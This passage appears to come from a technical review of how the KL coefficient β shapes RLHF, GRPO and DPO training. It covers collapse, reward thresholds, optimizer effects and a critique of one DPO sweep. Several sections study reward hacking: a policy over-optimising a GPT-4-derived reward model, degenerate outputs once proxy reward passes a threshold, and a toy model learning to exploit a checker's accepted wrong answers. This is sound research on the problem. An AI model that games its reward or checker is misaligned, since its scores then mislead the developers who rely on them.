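At smaller values of β, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose and GSM8K accuracy fell. AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the smallest β, so choosing β by that benchmark alone would have selected the value that harmed mathematics most. The scores probably diverged because GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judges AlpacaEval 2, so training harder against the reward model raises the AlpacaEval 2 score even as other abilities decline.

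The curves are too coarse to show whether the 13B decline is a jump or a slope. The widest gap in the sweep, from 0.025 to 0.01, is a factor of 2.5. The one-in-a-million exploit described earlier goes from 10% to 90% of outputs when the coefficient changes by a factor of only 1.4, so a whole crossover could occur between those two settings.

Another weakness of the comparison between the two reward models is that Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the rewards, and score ranges can differ greatly between reward models. If the 70B model's scores were less spread out, the same β would have restrained the policy more, and some of the apparent robustness would be due to the smaller spread. They did find PPO fairly insensitive to such differences, which makes this explanation less likely.

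Longer training had much the same effect as a smaller β. In a run with the 70B reward model that was extended to three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but GSM8K scores peaked after one pass and scores on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. Some of the longer runs collapsed entirely.

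### GRPO at zero and small β

Newer sweeps mostly use GRPO with automatic checkers, and many include β = 0. *AGPO*, whose MATH scores appeared earlier, also tested a GRPO variant on four other mathematics benchmarks. On all five, raising β from 0 to 0.001 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts changed by at most 0.9 points. That share depends on how varied the model's solutions are, so these results show no sign that variety collapsed at β = 0. However, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps without a penalty.

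*iGRPO* (2026) varied β from 0 to 0.001 for another variant of GRPO and found a similarly flat curve. The best average accuracy was 70.23%, at β = 0.0001, but the differences were small enough that the final recipe uses β = 0 for simplicity.

These flat curves cover a range in which the penalty hardly matters. At β = 0.001, the penalty for moving 100 nats from the reference model is 0.1, a tenth of the typical reward for a correct answer. The sweeps are therefore decent evidence that β = 0 and β = 0.001 give similar models after a run of moderate length. They provide little evidence about β = 0.05, where the penalty for the same move would be five times the reward for a correct answer.

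*Where to Look* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a test of whether models can explore a scene until they reach a target viewpoint. After supervised training, the model succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO lowered the success rate to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01, while the rate of stopping errors rose from 2.4% to 10.9% and 23.5%, respectively. A very large β would have kept the model at its starting point, so the supervised score can serve as a third point on the curve. Across the three points, success declines steadily as β decreases.

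Performance on the four task categories declined at different points. In one category, success fell from 38.4% to 19.2% at β = 0.05 and then to 12.8% at β = 0.01. In another, it fell from 40.8% to 32.8% and then to 20.8%, with more of the loss in the second step. With only two trained models, *Where to Look* cannot show how steep the declines were.

### Two kinds of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for two failures. The first is a loss of variety, which they usually measure by entropy, which falls as the model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. The second is a breakdown in accuracy. Either can happen quickly during a run, but β affects them differently.

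*ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a loss of variety in Gemma 4 E4B, a small model trained to turn questions into database queries. With β = 0, entropy collapsed within about 40 steps and accuracy then levelled off. Another run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. Its entropy stayed higher, and accuracy kept improving well after the first run's had levelled off.

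Both runs finished at β = 0 but behaved differently, so the final behaviour depended on earlier values of β (hysteresis). The runs give no evidence of a discontinuity at any positive β. If all correct queries earn the same reward, nothing in the objective at β = 0 would restore variety lost early in training, so a small penalty during the first 80 steps can have a lasting effect.

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,523 mathematics problems. The accuracy of their baseline methods collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, often with sharp spikes in entropy, meaning the outputs became more random. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.04 in GRPO delayed the collapse but substantially lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the penalty keeping the model too close to where it started.

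The apparent effect of β depends on when the runs stop, as in the earlier example of runs stopped at step 200. The smaller β looks better until its run collapses, and the larger β then looks better until its own run collapses.

Lu and colleagues also delayed collapse without a KL penalty by varying the wording and format of the instructions during training. One model continued to improve for more than 2,000 steps. This method did not prevent collapse altogether, but it shows that the time of collapse at β = 0 is not fixed.

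A larger β can coincide with less stable training. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared GRPO at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04. At the larger value, the model's answers abruptly became much longer and often nonsensical, stayed that way for about 200 steps, and then abruptly returned to normal. Answer length was far steadier at the smaller value. Yet the final scores on four tasks differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the larger β did slightly better on one of them. One comparison is not enough to establish that β caused the episode.

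### A threshold in reward

In PPO, whether training breaks down may depend on how high the proxy reward has climbed. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples and checked it ten times during training. Each time, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

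With ordinary PPO and three methods that rescale or clip the reward, the win rate began to fall when the proxy reward reached about 6.0, even though the proxy reward kept rising. The best checkpoint from ordinary PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.1% for the final checkpoint. The final checkpoint's response to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace included the phrases "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".

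Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect. Both changes hold the reward down, which is consistent with a threshold, but two values of β are too few to locate it.

#### From reward to β

At the exact optimum, the average reward rises continuously as β falls, so a threshold in average reward corresponds to a single value of β. How sharp the change looks in a sweep depends on how fast quality falls as reward rises, multiplied by how fast reward rises as β falls. The second rate is Var(r)/β².

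Suppose the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The average reward at the optimum is then 1 + 1/β, which reaches 6 at β = 0.2. If quality went from good to terrible as the average reward rose from 5.5 to 6.5, the whole change would occur between β = 0.222 and β = 0.182. A sweep that halved β each time could easily miss the intermediate quality levels in this steep crossover.

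In a run that stops before the optimum, the reward also depends on the number of steps. A run with a very small β might reach a reward of 6 early, while a run at β = 0.15 might reach it only much later. In this example, a run at β = 0.3 would never reach it, because its optimum has an average reward of only 4.3. The β at which trouble begins would therefore rise toward 0.2 as the runs got longer.

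The figure of 6.0 applies only to that reward model. Adding 10 to every score would leave the optimal policy unchanged but move the threshold to 16. Fu and colleagues also report a measure that such a shift does not affect, σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of an answer from the starting model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the starting model's answer. It matched the judge's win rates fairly well up to about 0.8, beyond which the win rate suddenly fell. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward lead of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

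With this probability as the reward itself, the final model's win rate was 70.8%. The best checkpoint was no better than ordinary PPO's best, so the main benefit was a longer period in which a developer could safely stop training.

The threshold may also depend on PPO, because Fu and colleagues saw no such breakdown with GRPO. They suggest that very high rewards destabilize a network that PPO trains to predict reward and GRPO does not have. If they are right, a threshold found with PPO would be a poor guide to β in GRPO, even with the same reward model.

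### An experiment with only 100 possible answers

An ordinary language model has too many possible answers to list them all and compare their trained probabilities with the Gibbs policy. Li, Pandey and Chen made this comparison possible by using a very small task. Each of their 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the model replies with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer with about 102,000 parameters, so Li and colleagues could compute the exact probability of every answer at every training step.

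The checker gives a reward of 1 to the correct product and to one designated wrong answer per prompt. In one version of the experiment, each prompt has its own wrong answer. In another, all 64 prompts share the same one, and other versions fall between these two. The checker's error rate is the same in every version.

Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44.1% of the time. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability assigned to accepted answers, averaged over prompts. This share, called the exploit share, is the main measurement. At the exact optimum, it would stay at 12.8% for every β above zero, because equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds.

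After 400 training steps without a KL penalty, the exploit share was 2.5% and accuracy was 97.4% when each prompt had its own wrong answer. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the exploit share was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. At the exact optimum, accuracy would approach 87.2% as β approached zero, so training did much better than the theory predicts when each prompt had its own wrong answer.

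#### Why sharing matters

This happens because all the prompts share the same weights. Suppose the checker accepts 17 as the answer to 6 × 7 but rejects it on the other 63 prompts. Training on 6 × 7 makes 17 more likely there, but training on the other prompts makes it less likely on them, and some of that effect carries over to 6 × 7. If the checker accepts 17 on every prompt, training on any of the 64 makes 17 more likely.

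A simplified calculation gives the balance. Let V be the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and assume it is the same on every prompt. GRPO and similar methods reinforce an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 1 − V for an accepted answer and −V for a rejected one. If a fraction u of the prompts accept a particular wrong answer, the net push is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

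The model therefore learns the wrong answer if the fraction of prompts on which it is accepted exceeds the current pass rate. In this experiment the pass rate started at about 0.475 and rose during training. By this calculation, training would at first strengthen an exploit that works on 70% of prompts, then weaken it once the pass rate exceeded 70%.

The full version of the formula weights each prompt by how often the model produces the wrong answer to it and how strongly the prompts are linked through the model's parameters. It predicted the direction of the influence from other prompts in 93% of cases when averaged over prompts, but in only 70% of cases for individual prompts. Other effects of sharing parameters were about as large as this one.

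To confirm that sharing the transformer across prompts was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy and trained every copy on that prompt alone. The exploit share then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same wrong answer. When all of them did, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

Even separate copies do not follow the Gibbs policy exactly. When two answers earn the same reward, a standard gradient update favours the one that is already more likely. This effect fades only as the pass rate approaches 100%. It may help explain why a single answer comes to dominate in other experiments with tied rewards.

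#### The learning rate can reverse the result

The next table shows how far the exploit share moved from its starting level, in percentage points, with the Adam optimizer and ten random seeds per setting.

| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All prompts share one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

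The shared exploit rose slightly on average at a learning rate of 0.001 but took over at 0.003, rising in all ten seeds. At 0.01, even the isolated exploits spread, and accuracy in that version fell to 27.5%. Li and colleagues also tried sampled GRPO, which computes updates from eight sampled answers per prompt, and the shared exploit rose by 66 points.

Those ten runs averaged +2.8, but their final exploit shares ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, which is below the starting level. A developer who trained one model at each β under these conditions could see a large difference between neighbouring values caused entirely by the random seed.

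#### Adding the KL penalty

As expected, the KL penalty pulled the model back toward the Gibbs policy. For the isolated exploits, raising β to 0.3 returned the exploit share to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, close to what the Gibbs formula gives for this starting model at that β. Accuracy fell because the Gibbs policy preserves cheating that ordinary training would have removed.

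Li and colleagues also tested which of the checker's errors a developer should fix first. They trained a model that could use both kinds of exploit, then compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted wrong answers, one per prompt. At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the shared exploit gave 98.7% accuracy, and removing the isolated ones gave 90.9%. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points.

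The experiment is far simpler than training a chatbot. The answers have only two tokens, the model learned the exploits from examples that the experimenters planted, and real exploits are more often a strategy shared by different answers than one identical string. The size of these effects in a large language model is unknown. Still, the experiment shows that a trained model can end up on either side of the Gibbs prediction, and that a setting other than β can determine which side.

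### Crystallization without a change in β

Some research describes training as a series of phase transitions without varying β. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare the loss of variety during training to a liquid turning into a crystal. They asked two families of models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, to make random choices, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9, using 15 tasks and 100 wordings. They compared each family's base model with the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

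The base models' choices depended heavily on the wording. One phrasing might favour 7 and another 1. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all wordings produced the same distribution, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one particular wording. Samanta and colleagues call that distribution the seed, by analogy with a seed crystal. DPO and reinforcement learning then raised the probability on the seed's most likely options by about 43% in OLMo 2 and 28% in Tülu 3. For numbers from 1 to 500, however, probability did not concentrate on the seed's main options.

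Crystallization is an analogy, and the data do not show how abrupt the main change was. With only one snapshot before supervised fine-tuning and one after, a gradual convergence over thousands of steps would look the same as a sudden one. Some resemblance between the seed and the fine-tuned model is also guaranteed, because the procedure picks the closest of 100 candidates. The stronger evidence is that a seed chosen using one model family's base model could also predict the fine-tuned behaviour of the other family.

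In these models, most of the variety across wordings had disappeared before preference optimization began. Raising β could not restore the base model's variety, because it would hold the policy closer to the fine-tuned reference model, which had already converged on one distribution.

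## Why β in DPO is not a simple distance control

In reinforcement learning, β multiplies an explicit penalty on distance from the reference model. DPO has no such penalty, and β appears only inside the loss −log σ(βΔ), where it affects both the margin Δ that training aims for and the size of each step toward it. Lowering β raises the target margin but shrinks each step, so a run of ordinary length can end up closer to the reference model.

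### The target and the push

Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and the data contain both verdicts in that proportion. The average DPO loss is then lowest at

Δ = ln[p/(1 − p)]/β

For p = 73%, the target margin is about 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01, which matches the usual reading that a smaller β lets the model move further. But most datasets contain only one preference label per pair. The loss then keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, at any β, so the target is infinite and the margin a run reaches depends on how the gradient changes during training.

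The push is the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ:

−β·σ(−βΔ)

The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at 1/2 and approaches zero once the margin Δ is several times 1/β, so a smaller β lets the margin grow further before this factor fades. But the full gradient weight is βσ(−βΔ), so a smaller β also makes the early updates weaker. At the start of training, the weight is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 31, and at a margin of 50 the weight is 5.6 times larger for β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore leads to a larger margin only if training lasts long enough.

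Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked the factor of β in front of the DPO gradient by training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is the gradient times a learning rate. At the first logged step, the average gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% as β varied from 0.0005 to 0.01.

This coupling comes from how the loss is scaled. IPO, a related method, illustrates this because papers write its loss in two ways. Both set a target margin inversely proportional to β, but the initial gradient is −2β for (βΔ − 1)² and −1/β for (Δ − 1/(2β))², the form that Kruzhilov analyses. A smaller β therefore means smaller steps in the first form and larger steps in the second.

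SimPO, another relative of DPO, drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. *ξ-DPO* (2026) finds that a larger β in SimPO strengthens the updates on pairs the model ranks wrongly and weakens those on pairs it already separates well. At a gap of 0.5, the gradient has almost vanished for β = 10 but not for β = 5. The net effect of changing β depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

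### Where training stops

Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance τ. Once the push on a pair falls below τ, further progress is negligible. The tolerance stands for several things at once, including noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Training stops when

β·σ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) equals 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), this means that e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and the final margin is

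Δ* = (1/β)·ln(β/τ − 1)

The push is strongest at the start, when it equals β/2. If β ≤ 2τ, the push is already within the tolerance at the first step, and the model learns nothing. Above 2τ, the final margin Δ* rises with β to a peak and then declines roughly as ln(β/τ)/β. Setting the derivative of Δ* to zero, with v = β/τ − 1, gives ln v = 1 + 1/v. This holds at v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ.

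With τ = 0.0006, the no-learning region ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.00275. Kruzhilov compared this curve with a sweep of 14 values of β, training Qwen3-4B with SGD on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table shows nine of those β values, with margins predicted using the same τ and values measured on held-out prompts and pairs.

| β | Predicted margin | Measured mean margin | KL distance (nats per token) |
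|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 73 | 0.61 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured curve has the predicted shape, with KL distance peaking near β = 0.0025. If β only controlled distance, the model trained at 0.002 should have moved much further than the one trained at 0.01, and the one trained at 0.0005 furthest of all. The formula predicts a margin about 1.5 times larger at β = 0.002 than at 0.01. The measured margin was 1.6 times larger and the KL distance 1.5 times larger. The close match in KL distance is partly luck, because the formula describes margins and Kruzhilov does not derive a general relation between margin and KL distance.

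Over most of the range, the formula predicts a margin three to four times the measured mean. The formula describes a single pair that trains until the push fades, whereas the mean covers a very uneven set of pairs. At β = 0.0025, the median margin was 87, but 5% of pairs had margins above about 700. Kruzhilov therefore fits the height of the curve separately, with a factor of about 0.35. The value of τ also comes from this sweep. The peak gives 0.00060 and a fit to the curve's shape gives 0.00064, but their agreement is only a consistency check because both estimates use the same runs.

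The prediction fails most clearly inside the no-learning region. At β = 0.001, the model moved 0.35 nats per token, or more than 100 nats over a 300-token answer. Even at β = 0.0005, the distance would be about 13 nats. Kruzhilov attributes such movement to random updates and finite-sample effects and does not treat the region's edge as absolute.

### An edge that can pass for a behavioural threshold

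Suppose DPO teaches a model to refuse a certain kind of request, and a developer lowers β from 0.0025 to 0.0005. In a setup like Kruzhilov's, the model would end up much closer to the reference, and the refusals might largely disappear. The developer could conclude that refusal has a critical β, when the updates had become too weak to teach refusal.

The formula predicts that the margin rises very steeply at this edge, from 0 at β = 0.0012 to 119 at 0.0013 and 424 at 0.002. The rise is still continuous, so the predicted curve has a kink at the edge rather than a jump. The measured margin changes more gradually there than the formula predicts.

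The clearest sign that the optimizer is responsible is that the edge depends on the learning rate, while the exact optimum does not. In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate if the noise stays the same, so doubling the rate would move the edge from 0.0012 to 0.0006. Without noise, a long enough run would have no such edge, since the initial push of β/2 is positive for every β above zero. Anyone interpreting a jump in a DPO sweep, such as the one Pollanen reports for Mistral-7B, needs to rule out this kind of effect first.

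Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it by a constant, which gives

(1/β)·ln[(1 + e^(−βΔ))/2]

This loss has the same minimum as the original, but its push is σ(−βΔ), without the β in front. The stopping margin becomes (1/β)·ln[(1 − τ)/τ], which rises steadily as β falls. Under SGD, the change is equivalent to keeping the original loss and multiplying the learning rate by 1/β. Kruzhilov matched the learning rates this way at β = 0.01 and found no statistically significant difference on two benchmarks in eight pairs of runs. That supports the algebra, but the SGD tests of the new loss used only β = 0.01 and 0.02, too few values to show that the peak disappears.

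### AdamW mostly cancels the extra factor

DPO code usually uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a smaller β shrinks every gradient by the same factor, the estimate shrinks by that factor too, and the step stays the same. The step changes only when the gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, normally 10⁻⁸, becomes significant.

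Kruzhilov estimates from training logs the β at which this constant halves the size of the first steps. It is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on another dataset. At nine times these values, the slowdown is 10%. Both thresholds fall by a factor of ten or more as the gradients grow during training. Clipping the gradients or increasing the constant would raise the thresholds.

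The Qwen3-4B runs agree with this estimate. With AdamW, the models trained at β = 10⁻⁶ and below stayed near the reference, while the one trained at β = 0.001 clearly learned. So there is still a no-learning region under AdamW, but it lies far below the usual DPO range of 0.01 to 0.2. All of Kruzhilov's runs trained small added matrices (LoRA) on models of at most about 4 billion parameters, so the thresholds could differ for larger models or full fine-tuning.

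AdamW does not cancel the other factor in the gradient, σ(−βΔ), so β still affects when the gradient shrinks. In a short run, this effect may be negligible. If training ends at a margin Δ of about 50, σ(−βΔ) is still 0.488 at β = 0.001 and 0.499 at β = 0.0001. The two runs would follow almost the same path, and the distance they covered would depend on the learning rate and the number of steps. A sweep at such small values would therefore look flat even if the exact optimum changed greatly.

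### The same loss can hide different models

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 therefore give the same loss, 0.313. A margin of 50 can look like failure at β = 0.001, where the loss is 0.668, barely below the starting value of 0.693, and like success at β = 0.1, where the loss is 0.007.

Kruzhilov demonstrated the problem by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with two settings. In one, β was 0.01; in the other, β was twice as large and the learning rate half as large. The results are averages over four random seeds:

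| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL distance (nats per token) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

One model moved about three times as far as the other and did much worse on the benchmark, but a developer comparing only their losses would consider them equivalent. The losses were similar because both runs had the same product of learning rate and β, which led them to similar values of βΔ. The same kind of comparison on HelpSteer3 gave a tenfold difference in KL distance, but that ratio is less reliable because it comes from one seed and the smaller distance was only 0.008 nats per token.

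Validation losses do not always coincide when the learning rate times β is equal. On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier preference dataset, they differed by up to 0.03 during training. A lower DPO loss at one β than at another still does not show which model learned more or moved further from the reference model. Kruzhilov avoids this problem by setting the coefficient in the validation loss to 1 for every model. Measuring the KL distance directly also avoids it.

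### When the optimum reverses a preference

A different threshold would remain even with perfect optimization. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. By the crossing formula, the optimal policy favours the preferred answer in such a pair only when

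β < (reward gap) / |ln[π₀(preferred)/π₀(rejected)]|

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same relation using the share of raters who prefer an answer. At the optimum, the model's odds equal the reference model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the reference model favours B by 1,000 to 1. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy still favours B by about 10 to 1. At β = 0.2 the odds are nearly even, and at β = 0.1 the policy favours A by about 1,000 to 1. The ranking reverses at a single value of β, but the probabilities change smoothly with β.

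Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if β is below this threshold for every pair. The threshold is correct, but the equivalence claim is too strong. If the data contain both verdicts for each pair in the right proportions, DPO's best margin is the reward gap divided by β, as in RLHF, even when the resulting policy still favours the rejected answer. With only one verdict per pair, DPO's best margin is infinite and RLHF's is finite, whether β is above or below the threshold. The proof that the objectives differ above the threshold uses this one-verdict loss, but the same step would also show that they differ below it.

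### Thresholds spread across a dataset

Each pair has its own threshold, so the pairs in a dataset need not all change at the same β. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues calculate that the optimum would still favour the rejected answer in 45.5% of pairs. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7.

A further experiment used a reference model deliberately worsened by fine-tuning on rejected answers from 20% of the data. This reference favoured the rejected answer in 53.2% of pairs, and the optimum at β = 0.1 would do so in 52.9%. Perfect training at that β would therefore reverse only about 0.3% of the pairs. When the fine-tuning used 30% or 40% of the data, the difference was just 0.1 percentage points.

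If the original model's log-odds follow a normal distribution and every pair has the average reward gap of 0.02, the optimum ranks about 45% of pairs wrongly at β = 0.1, 44% at 0.01, 30% at 0.001, 6% at 0.0003 and almost none at 0.0001. Most of the change happens without a jump over roughly a factor of ten in β, and differences in the reward gap between pairs would probably spread it out further.

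These values depend heavily on the reward scale. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.02 means judges prefer the better answer only 50.5% of the time, which is implausibly weak for a typical pair. With a gap of 1, the share of wrong rankings under the same assumptions would be 37% at β = 0.1 and 1% at β = 0.01. Chen and colleagues infer reward gaps from rater agreement and also get a more favourable result. They calculate that the optimum for Tülu 2 7B would rank at least 91% of the pairs in one dataset correctly at every β they considered.

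A reversed ranking also doesn't necessarily change what users see. A longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability, so the reference model may assign the rejected answer a higher probability merely because it is shorter. At 1 nat per token, 50 extra tokens lower the total by 50 nats. Both answers may also be so improbable that the model would practically never generate either.

Trained models fall well short of the optimum. The DPO version of Tülu 2 7B ranked only 42% of those pairs correctly, and Chen and colleagues find that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking. One reason is that the loss falls as the model improves relative to the reference model, even if the ranking stays wrong. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats and β = 0.1. When training has cut this gap to 5 nats, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20 and the pair's gradient weight is 36% of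 its initial value, but the model still favours the rejected answer.

Training reverses a pair only if it produces a margin larger than the reference model's preference for the rejected answer. By Kruzhilov's formula with τ = 0.0006, the largest margin training can reach is about 51 at β = 0.1, 275 at 0.01 and zero at 0.001. With SGD, the number of reversed pairs could therefore rise and then fall as β decreases, while at the exact optimum it would only rise.

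## The DPO sweep that reported jumps, and how well the claim holds

The optimizer alone can produce peaks and steep edges in a DPO sweep. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen trains three language models at 13 values of β and reports more abrupt changes, concluding that the results have "cliffs, not just slopes". The data support a broad rise and fall in one model's scores on logic questions, but the evidence for a jump is much weaker.

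### Thirteen values, three models

The models were Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, all pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Pollanen trained a fresh copy at each of 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, using LoRA and AdamW for 200 steps of four preference pairs each. Six of the values lie between 0.006 and 0.015, where coarser sweeps had looked unstable.

Fourteen fixed probes then tested each model. Three covered logic, three arithmetic, four output format, two resistance to false claims (labelled sycophancy) and two negated questions. A positive probe margin means that the model favours the correct answer. These are some of the averages for Mistral-7B, with one run at each β:

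| β | Logic | Format | Sycophancy | Reported DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | +1.09 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | −1.81 | 3.1 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | −0.13 | +1.56 | 3.8 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | −0.52 | +0.82 | 5.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | −0.70 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | +1.29 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | +1.55 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | +1.25 | 5.3 |
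| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | +0.87 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | +1.30 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 | +0.39 | 5.0 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | −1.24 | +0.40 | 6.9 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | −0.09 | 8.3 |

Arithmetic barely moved, staying between +2.34 and +2.81. Logic was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen calls the "logic-positive pocket". Training also became steadier around the same β values. Roughness, which Pollanen defines as the average absolute change in the DPO margin from one step to the next, fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009.

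The other models had no such band. LLaMA-2's format and sycophancy scores moved, but its logic score hardly changed, and Qwen-1.5 changed gradually in every category. At β = 0.01, the average logic score was −0.95 for LLaMA-2 and +1.08 for Qwen-1.5. Mistral-7B's behaviour is therefore not a general consequence of this range of β.

### Seed noise and a broad hump

Pollanen repeated the β = 0.006 run with five random seeds. Mistral's logic score had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the scores of two runs that differ only in their seed would typically be about 0.18 apart. Between β = 0.008 and 0.009, the score fell by 0.22, from +0.16 to −0.06, which chance alone could explain.

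The same goes for the whole band from β = 0.008 to 0.020, where the six scores average +0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10, less than the spread between seeds at β = 0.006. Noise around a constant true value near zero would produce these alternating signs. However, the sweep used the same seed throughout, so its runs may share some noise, which would make differences between neighbouring runs more reliable than this calculation implies.

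The wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Logic averages −0.51 over the four smallest values of β and −0.41 over the two largest. If seed noise is similar at every β, the average of the middle six scores is more than four standard errors above both. So Mistral's logic score probably rises and then falls as β increases. The steepest part of the rise, from −0.23 at β = 0.006 to +0.16 at 0.008, is about 2.2 times the typical difference between seeds, but one difference that large is unsurprising among 12 pairs of neighbouring values.

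Five runs at β = 0.01, trained as the control group for the paper's hysteresis test, averaged +0.29, which supports a positive logic score near the top of the hump. They also show that a single run is weak evidence. If the sweep's run at 0.01 (+0.04) was one of these five, the other four averaged +0.35, and the standard deviation across all five was at least 0.14. That is about as large as at β = 0.006, where Pollanen reports a peak in variance and interprets it as a sign of a nearby transition.

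The sycophancy results are noisier still. The sweep gives +1.25 at β = 0.01, but the five control runs average −0.75. Pollanen observes that the two sycophancy probes agree in sign only near β = 0.009 to 0.010 and takes this as further evidence of a distinct regime. Because results vary this much between seeds, the agreement could easily disappear in a second sweep.

### An average that crosses zero while no answer changes

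The logic score averages three items. At β = 0.01, one syllogism scored +2.38, another scored −0.62, and a question about ordering scored −1.62. The average is slightly positive because the model's strong preference on the first item just outweighs its errors on the other two. Replacing any of the three items could move the average well away from zero, and the pocket would then appear elsewhere or vanish.

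Pollanen also reports that the first syllogism was positive at every β, the second was positive only at β = 0.001, and the ordering question was never positive. Mistral-7B therefore favoured the correct answer on one of the three items inside the pocket, as it did at every setting outside it except β = 0.001. At that setting it favoured the correct answer on two items, and its average logic score was the lowest in the sweep.

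Each item's outcome stays the same across the pocket. The apparent switch comes from applying a threshold of zero to the average of three items, although zero separates right from wrong only for a single item. This is the reverse of the usual measurement artifact, in which a pass mark makes gradual progress look sudden.

A better candidate for an abrupt change is at the bottom of the grid, where Mistral's format score fell from +4.44 to −0.62 between β = 0.0005 and 0.001. That drop of 5.06 is far larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.12 for format at β = 0.006. Pollanen describes this as structure that "erodes" and gives it less attention than logic. But the drop depends on one run at the end of the grid, and the sweep tested no values between 0.0005 and 0.001, so it could equally be a steep slope or a failed run.

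There is also no row for the model before DPO. Pollanen infers a hierarchy of difficulty because format, sycophancy and negation are already positive at the smallest β, while logic becomes positive only at 0.008. But if the original Mistral-7B had a format score near +4.4, training at the smallest β taught it nothing about format and only did less damage than training at larger values.

### Is the reported margin Δ or βΔ?

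Pollanen gives no formula for the DPO margins in the table, so they could be Δ itself or Δ multiplied by β. These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about which models moved furthest.

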